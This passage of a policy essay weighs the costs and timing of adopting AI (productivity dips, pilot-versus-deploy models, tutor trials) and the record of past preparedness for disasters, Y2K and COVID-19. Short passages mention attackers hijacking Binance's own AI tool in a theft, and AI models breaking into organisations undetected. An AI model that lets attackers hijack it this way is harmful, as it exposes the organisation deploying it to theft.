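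The count somewhat overstates the change, because clearer instructions led agencies to report more uses and some agencies listed ordinary statistical software as AI. It also gives every use the same weight, whether the AI helps one office write summaries or helps decide who receives benefits. The count cannot show whether agencies are catching up with private companies, which have been adopting AI too.

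Among the AI projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not been deployed. Federal budgeting is one reason to expect delay, because it begins a year and a half before the financial year. An agency that asked for money in April 2026 would receive it in October 2027 at the earliest. Security approval covers a system as it was when officials assessed it, so a major change usually requires another assessment. Brookings warns that a pilot may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

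Agencies have been slower to add safeguards. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies gave details. Yet since the start of 2025 the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. These figures support Vaintrob's concern about dependence on suppliers, but they also suggest that pushing agencies to adopt faster could increase that dependence unless they hire people first.

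### Why productivity can fall first

Much of the cost of adopting AI comes on top of the supplier's bill, because staff may have to clean up data, learn new skills and reorganise their work before a company can use a tool well. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain how these costs can distort productivity statistics for any technology with many uses, such as computing.

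If a company's 100 employees each produce €100,000 of goods a year, moving ten of them to preparing for AI cuts annual output from €10 million to €9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten may have created €1 million worth of better data and working methods that don't appear in the accounts. If all 100 later return to production and the improvements raise output to €11.5 million, productivity appears to have risen by 15% from the start, but some of that gain is the return on the uncounted investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in a J shape.

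"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure, after adjusting for uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software. If AI follows the same pattern, disappointing early statistics are weak evidence that it is failing.

### Losses in American factories

A company may also lose real output while it adjusts. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) followed tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses, using census surveys from 2017 and 2021 and other official records. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.33% for an increase of one standard deviation in AI use, a typical difference between plants.

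The researchers estimated a loss of about 44% using a method designed to separate cause from correlation. That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the necessary skills. Plants that were ready for AI and would have adopted it anyway probably lost much less. But the first group is the relevant one for a government or company thinking of pushing reluctant units to adopt.

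Unfinished goods piled up in plants that used AI, and managers bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst, and many of them dropped proven routines associated with "lean" manufacturing, which relies on small stocks and on workers dealing with problems as they arise. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' productivity loss to this change. An organisation could try to avoid that part of the loss by keeping its old checks in place until it has evidence that the new system works.

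The surviving early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Across companies of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Plants that did not use AI but belonged to companies that did also appear to have become more productive, so the losses at individual plants may overstate their owners' losses.

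The surveys did not record the year each plant adopted AI, so the data cannot show how long a typical plant took to recover. Recovery time matters because a new generation of AI could force a plant to redesign its work before it has made up its losses. For example, a plant that loses 4% of a year's output in each of three years and then gains 3% a year needs another four years to make up the loss. If it has to redesign its work after year five, it will still be 6% of a year's output behind when the next dip begins.

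These results come from before ChatGPT, when few factories used much AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any in 2021. An office that gives its staff a chatbot today has less equipment to rearrange than a factory did. An agency that uses AI to handle benefit claims from start to finish would have to change much more, so the factory results may be a better guide to its costs.

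### Are companies waiting?

Managers report different returns from AI. A review from Harvard's Belfer Center describes several surveys in which most companies reported no value from AI yet. In a 2025 survey by the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective, 74% of respondents reported a positive return from generative AI. The surveys covered different kinds of AI, and managers who estimate their own returns may count the hours a tool saves but not the hours spent learning to use it.

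Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues (2026) found that firms whose employees' work was more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after ChatGPT's launch. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reports that Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues attribute this to the option value of waiting while AI's costs and benefits are uncertain.

Lenders also responded to the uncertainty. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the interest that American companies paid on their bonds with the rate on government debt. After ChatGPT's release, the difference widened by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure to generative AI. That would add almost $800,000 a year to the interest on $1 billion of debt. The share prices of exposed companies rose over the same period. Shareholders gain if a company reorganises successfully around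 AI, while lenders receive at most the agreed repayment and may lose money if the reorganisation fails.

More recent evidence suggests that companies are not delaying investment. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that companies whose shares move more closely with AI stocks increased their capital spending faster after September 2025. Their research spending did not grow significantly faster once the comparison accounted for other differences between companies. This finding on capital spending and the investment result from Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues can both be right, because they use different measures of exposure. Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues measured it by the work that employees do, while share prices reflect what investors expect, and a company could score high on one measure and low on the other. Companies may also have become less cautious as AI improved between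 2022 and 2025.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

The option value that can justify delaying readiness spending also applies to buying AI, but a company has a third choice. It can run a pilot, a limited trial that builds skills without committing the whole organisation. Tewari compares the three choices in a model with two dates, now and later. Using AI at either date earns

A × k × m,

where A is the importance of the task, k is the organisation's own capability and m is the ability of the best available AI, called the frontier. A company that waits or runs a pilot sees the later frontier before it decides whether to pay for full deployment. A company that deploys now earns money at both dates, but its system captures only part of any later progress.

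Suppose A, current capability, the current frontier and the discount factor (the weight on later earnings) are all 1, and full deployment costs 1.5. The later frontier is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so its average is 2.

- **Wait.** If the frontier stays at 1, deployment would lose money and the company declines. If it reaches 3, deployment earns 3 − 1.5. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.
- **Pilot.** A pilot costs 0.2 and raises capability to 1.3. If the frontier reaches 3, the company earns 1.3 × 3 − 1.5 = 2.4. If it stays at 1, the company still declines. The pilot is worth 0.5 × 2.4 − 0.2 = 1.0.
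- **Deploy now.** The company pays 1.5, earns 1 now, and later earns 1 plus the share of progress its system captures. With a share of 20%, deployment is worth 1 − 1.5 + 1.2 = 0.7. With 80%, it is worth 1.3.

Deploying now is therefore the best choice if the system captures more than half of later progress, and the pilot is best if the system captures less. A system built around one supplier's model might capture very little, while one that lets the company swap models without rebuilding everything else would capture much more.

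The table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Wait | Pilot | Deploy, capturing 20% | Deploy, capturing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Later frontier certain to be 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Faster progress (later frontier 2 or 4) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Pilot teaches nothing | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Deployment teaches as much as the pilot | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 1.84 |
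| Delay loses business worth 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but it raises the pilot's value so much that the pilot becomes worth more than even a system that captures 80% of later gains. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox", in which the prospect of better AI can be a reason not to commit to AI today. Uncertainty also raises the value of waiting and of pilots, because a company can decide not to deploy if progress disappoints, but it does not change the value of deploying now.

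In the basic example, the company learns nothing from deployment, an assumption that favours the pilot. If staff learn as much from full use as from a trial, deployment is narrowly the best option even when it captures only 20% of later progress. It is also the best option if the company would lose enough customers by delaying. If the company learns nothing useful from a pilot, the pilot is worse than waiting, even if the demonstration is impressive.

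Vaintrob and the sceptics would put different numbers into this model. She thinks that experience is valuable and that delay reduces a government's ability to govern, which favours an early start. The sceptics expect systems to become outdated quickly. American security approvals give some support to the sceptics, since an agency that needs a new assessment for every major upgrade will benefit less from AI's progress. Faster approval for upgrades would therefore strengthen the case for deploying early.

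Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI and business software, and discloses that its investments could be affected. Readers can check the algebra, so this interest matters more for Tewari's judgments about what companies are likely to learn from pilots and how easily they can make systems replaceable. The paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real companies. The model also treats replaceability as free, although replaceable systems can be slower and more expensive to build.

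The model has only two dates, so it cannot represent a company that runs one pilot after another and never deploys anything. To prevent this, Tewari proposes deciding beforehand which result will lead to full deployment and which will end the project. The many federal projects still at the pilot stage would benefit from such a trigger for adoption.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Some of the best evidence on early adoption comes from schools, because researchers can assign AI tutors at random and measure what students learn. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

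| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the AI tutor |
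| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and in Sierra Leone it equaled more than a year of typical progress. The stronger students gained most. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

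Averaging these results would give an effect close to zero, which would describe neither Sierra Leone nor the American university well. The students differed in age and country, and they used different products for different subjects. Test scores and course grades also measure different things, since a grade may include homework or participation. The amount of learning that one standard deviation represents also depends on how much scores vary within each group.

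How schools used the tutors may explain some of the difference. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while students in Tennessee seldom used the AI tutor. A school that bought it for them would have paid for something most of them didn't use. But the trials did not compare teacher-led and optional use of the same tutor, so this explanation is a guess. Google was also testing its own product, which is a good reason for others to repeat the trial.

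A school system can learn more from its own trial than from the average of trials elsewhere. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Sierra Leone, it would need about 230 students with the tutor and 230 without, or more if it assigned whole classes rather than individual students. A city could manage a pilot of that size, but a single small school would do better to join with others or wait for their results.

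### The Binance theft

Adopting AI can also give attackers a new way in. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

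The tool was one of Binance's own. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that it was the only new element in the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. Counting the whole $6.3 billion as a cost of adopting AI would therefore be wrong. Nobody has established whether the thieves would have succeeded without the tool.

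Even a small increase in risk can outweigh the savings from a tool when the possible loss is so large. If an AI tool raised the chance of a theft like this from 1% to 2% a year, it would add $63 million to the expected annual loss. The tool would have to save more than that each year to be worth using.

Security losses can also change the choice between deploying and running a pilot. In the basic example, suppose full use of AI causes expected security losses of 0.2 at each date, while a small isolated pilot causes none. The value of deploying a system that captures 80% of later progress falls from 1.3 to 0.9. The value of the pilot falls only from 1.0 to 0.9, because the company goes on to full deployment half the time and then faces these losses at only one date. If the losses are any higher, the pilot is the better choice.

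The size of these losses depends heavily on what the tool is allowed to do. An assistant that drafts replies to the public can embarrass an agency or leak the documents it reads. If it can also approve payments, an attacker who hijacks it could steal the agency's money. An agency could start with the drafting assistant and keep payments under separate human control until it has tested whether an attacker can hijack the tool.

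## Did past preparations pay for themselves?

Governments cannot stage a national catastrophe to test their preparations, so the claim that preparation pays for itself has to rest on past programmes. The evidence is good for American spending on preparing for natural disasters, but more doubtful for the repair of computers before the year 2000. Researchers still disagree about readiness for COVID-19.

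### Floods and hurricanes

The best-known estimate, from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), is that $1 of disaster preparedness avoids about $15 of damage. They used data on federal spending, disaster damage and election results across the 3,141 US counties, and separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

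Healy and Malhotra found that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for earlier damage and national trends. Simply comparing counties with each other would mislead, because governments often pay for defences where a disaster has just happened. Damage there would probably fall anyway, since a milder period usually follows a very bad one.

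Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending cost $6.7 million, a return of $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so the researchers added later benefits, assuming 4% interest and defences that lose 6% of their value each year. This raised the total return to about $15 per dollar.

The estimate's margin of error implies a return of anywhere from $1.60 to $13 in the first cycle, or roughly $3 to $27 in total. Other estimates are mostly lower. The Congressional Budget Office put the return on one federal programme at about $3 per dollar, with significant uncertainty. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated $6 for federal grants, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Data Highlight State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019) reports returns for individual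 states ranging from just over $3 in California to nearly $7 in Kansas.

Preparedness paid for itself by all of these estimates, but they are averages over projects that governments chose to fund. If officials pick the most urgent projects first, the next one will return less. Healy and Malhotra also found that spending to improve emergency response, such as training firefighters, had no clear effect on damage. They counted only damage to property and crops, so they would have missed any lives that better training saved.

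### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra found that voters gave governments little reason to spend more on prevention, even if it pays this well. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Only payments to individuals had this effect, and preparedness spending won no votes. By the 2004 election, the government was spending about one cent on preparing for natural disasters for every dollar of relief, or five cents including a large firefighting programme aimed mostly at terrorism.

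In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters are short-sighted. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred relief. Support for prevention held up after people read opposing arguments, and most Republicans and people who distrust government also favored it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

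Both findings can be true. People may want prevention but never hear that an official has paid for it, whereas they notice a relief cheque. Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment, found Americans equally interested in preparedness and relief. If voters do value preparedness, officials could gain support by publicising their work on it. Counties that received grants under Project Impact, a well-publicised federal preparedness scheme of the late 1990s, swung slightly more towards the president's party than other counties, though other differences between them may explain this.

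Public interest also fades quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the flood defences among the top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, though the questions differed somewhat. A government that starts designing a programme after a disaster may finish it when few people still care.

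### The year-2000 problem

Many early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–500 billion worldwide preparing for this, including about $100 billion in the United States, according to Slate. The $500 billion figure has a weak basis, because the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) attributes it to a journalist at *Newsweek*. When the date changed, people reported hundreds of faults, including delayed Medicare payments and duplicate credit card bills, but no serious disruption.

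The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points to places that did little and had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reopened without much trouble. Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and left the others until something broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

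Defenders of the spending reply that repairs made elsewhere protected the late starters. The Senate committee lists several ways this could have happened: American companies had already developed diagnostic tools, multinationals repaired their systems wherever they operated, and latecomers learned from others' mistakes. Some organisations set their clocks back or worked by hand for a while. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that large companies in Italy and Spain had not ignored the problem, even if their governments said little about it.

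Quiggin answers that help from abroad could not have protected Italy if the danger lay in millions of devices that each needed checking. He adds that if borrowing other countries' work was safe, Australia should have done it too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. But not every country could have relied on borrowing, since somebody had to do the original work.

The defenders are most convincing about shared software, where one repair by the supplier can protect every customer, and much less so about equipment that didn't depend on the date. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that a government organisation on whose board he sat was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

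Better testing could have settled part of this dispute in advance. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. A random sample of 10,000 chips would include at least 200 failures at the first rate and probably none at the second. A modest trial in 1998 might therefore have made much of the checking unnecessary. The Senate committee still considers the spending justified by what people knew at the time. That is a reasonable defence of starting the work, but a weaker argument for checking everything before testing a sample.

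Managers had little reason to question the expense, because anyone who skipped repairs risked blame and lawsuits if a system failed, while anyone who overspent could say that the repairs had worked. These incentives led to too much preparation, whereas politicians' incentives lead to too little preparation for floods. Quiggin suggests officially assigning someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when it considered new saints.

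### Why success looks like waste

Both sides said the quiet New Year had proved them right, but it would have been just as quiet if the bug had been harmless as if it had been dangerous and repaired well.

Suppose that people beforehand thought the bug equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a harmless bug would certainly have caused no disruption. The table shows how much a quiet New Year in each kind of country should change their minds.

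| Country | Chance of a quiet New Year if the bug was dangerous | Chance that the bug was dangerous, after a quiet New Year |
|---|---|---|
| Made thorough repairs | 95% | 49% |
| Did little, with no outside help | 20% | 17% |
| Did little, but others' repairs protected it | 70% | 41% |

When a country that had repaired everything saw few Y2K failures, neither side should have claimed victory, because the result showed almost nothing about whether the repairs were needed. Few failures in a country that did nothing are good evidence that the bug was harmless, unless other countries' repairs protected it. The argument about Italy therefore matters most, but it depends on facts that nobody collected. Australia's official review ran to 17 pages and did not weigh costs against benefits. Organisations also had no incentive to report faults. The Senate committee counted 32 countries that reported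 no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had reported many.

Healy and Malhotra could get better evidence because floods and storms are common and spending varied from county to county. A government can create similar evidence on purpose. It could introduce a new security programme in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals a year before the rest, then compare the two groups. It could also record every attack the programme stopped, so that there would be some evidence of the programme's work even in a quiet year.

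### The best-prepared countries in 2019

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19, scored 195 countries on measures including their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. The United States and Britain then had some of the heaviest reported death tolls among rich countries, while New Zealand had very few deaths in the first two years.

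Early statistical studies also cast doubt on the index. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded to COVID-19. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that higher scores were associated with a greater burden of the disease.

Those comparisons have two serious faults. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, and the virus was far more likely to kill older people. They also tend to count deaths more completely. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and researchers use people's ages to estimate how many deaths each would have had with an average response.

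| | Older country, high score | Younger country, low score |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 9,500 | 3,000 |
| Share of deaths reported | 95% | 25% |
| Actual deaths | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Deaths expected from age | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected | 0.5 | 1.5 |

By reported deaths, the older country did three times as badly. After both corrections, it did three times as well.

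Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made corrections of this kind for 183 countries, using estimates of all deaths above the normal level. Countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer deaths than their age structure would predict. But the result did not hold with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. A 2022 study in *The Lancet*, covering 177 countries, also adjusted for age and for missed infections and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

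The perverse early result was therefore probably a measurement error, but the evidence that the index predicted protection is mixed. One likely reason is that the index measured what countries had, such as laboratories and plans, which help only if leaders use them and the public cooperates. A high average can also hide a serious weakness, as in the United States, which ranked 175th in the index for access to healthcare.

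### Scoring countries on AI

Measures of AI readiness could mislead in the same ways. A country that monitors AI incidents carefully will report more of them, so it may look less safe than one that notices nothing. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into this year had not noticed, so they would have looked secure in a simple count of reported incidents.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and combines measures of digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore, Denmark and the United States scored highest in the first edition, published in 2024. The index is meant to show how well a country could adopt AI and share the gains, so a finance ministry might find it useful. Emergency planners should not rely on it, because it does not show whether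 a country could cope with an AI-assisted attack.

The IMF chose the components of its AI Preparedness Index because economists expect them to help countries adopt AI. When it introduced the index, it had no later outcomes to test it against. Rich countries score much higher than poor ones, so to pass a fair test, the index would have to predict who benefits from AI better than national income alone does.

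*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) divides a country's position on harm from AI into vulnerability, such as its reliance on digital services; coping capacity, such as emergency teams and medical stockpiles; and adaptive capacity, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA. So far the framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. It leaves out loss of control over AI because researchers have not yet defined that risk well enough to assess a country's ability to deal with it.

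The group tried the framework on Australia and found gaps in medical stockpiles and in the government's own cybersecurity. It gave the country no overall score because nobody has defined adequate resilience, so there is no score to check against outcomes yet. The researchers call the framework a preliminary input to planning. They drew on the Global Health Security Index for biological risks, so any weakness in that index could carry over into the framework.

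The cyber score would be the easiest to check because attacks are frequent, while a biological score may go untested for decades. When a flaw in widely used software becomes public, researchers could see whether countries with high coping scores install the fix sooner and restore services faster. They would need to choose a measure of success beforehand and allow for how many vulnerable systems each country has.

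### What carries over to AI

The Canberra Times reports that Australia's Treasury noted the timing of the year-2000 problem was "known precisely", which gave firms time to arrange alternatives. Managers could plan backwards from 31 December 1999 and end the work soon afterwards. AI has no such date, so the people who run a readiness programme need another way to decide when to begin, expand or end it.

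Disaster spending is a much better guide to ordinary cyberattacks than to an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Ordinary cyberattacks happen constantly and affect some organisations more than others, while there are no 20-year county records for the other two threats.

Storms also don't adapt to the defences built against them, so those defences lose value slowly. Healy and Malhotra's $15 figure depends on a loss of only 6% a year. At that rate, and with interest at 4%, a defence that avoids €2 million of damage in its first year avoids about €21 million over its life. If better AI tools halve its value every year, the total falls to about €3.9 million. A government could sensibly pay €5 million for the defence in the first case but not in the second.

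The difference is a reason to prefer defences that work whatever tool the attacker uses, such as offline backups and clean indoor air. A filter that recognises this year's attacks may still be worth buying, but the buyer should treat it as a yearly expense.

*A Framework for a Comprehensive National Future Readiness Index* (Jawad and Sala-i-Martin, 2025) distinguishes temporary shocks, after which a country should return to normal, from permanent ones, after which it should change. Its example of a permanent shock is the arrival of the car, with a government in 1905 protecting farriers and carriage makers while it waited for the horse trade to recover. Preparation for a flood succeeds when a town returns to normal, and a hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack can aim for the same recovery. But a labour ministry that restores every job AI has changed may be bringing back work that is no longer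 needed.
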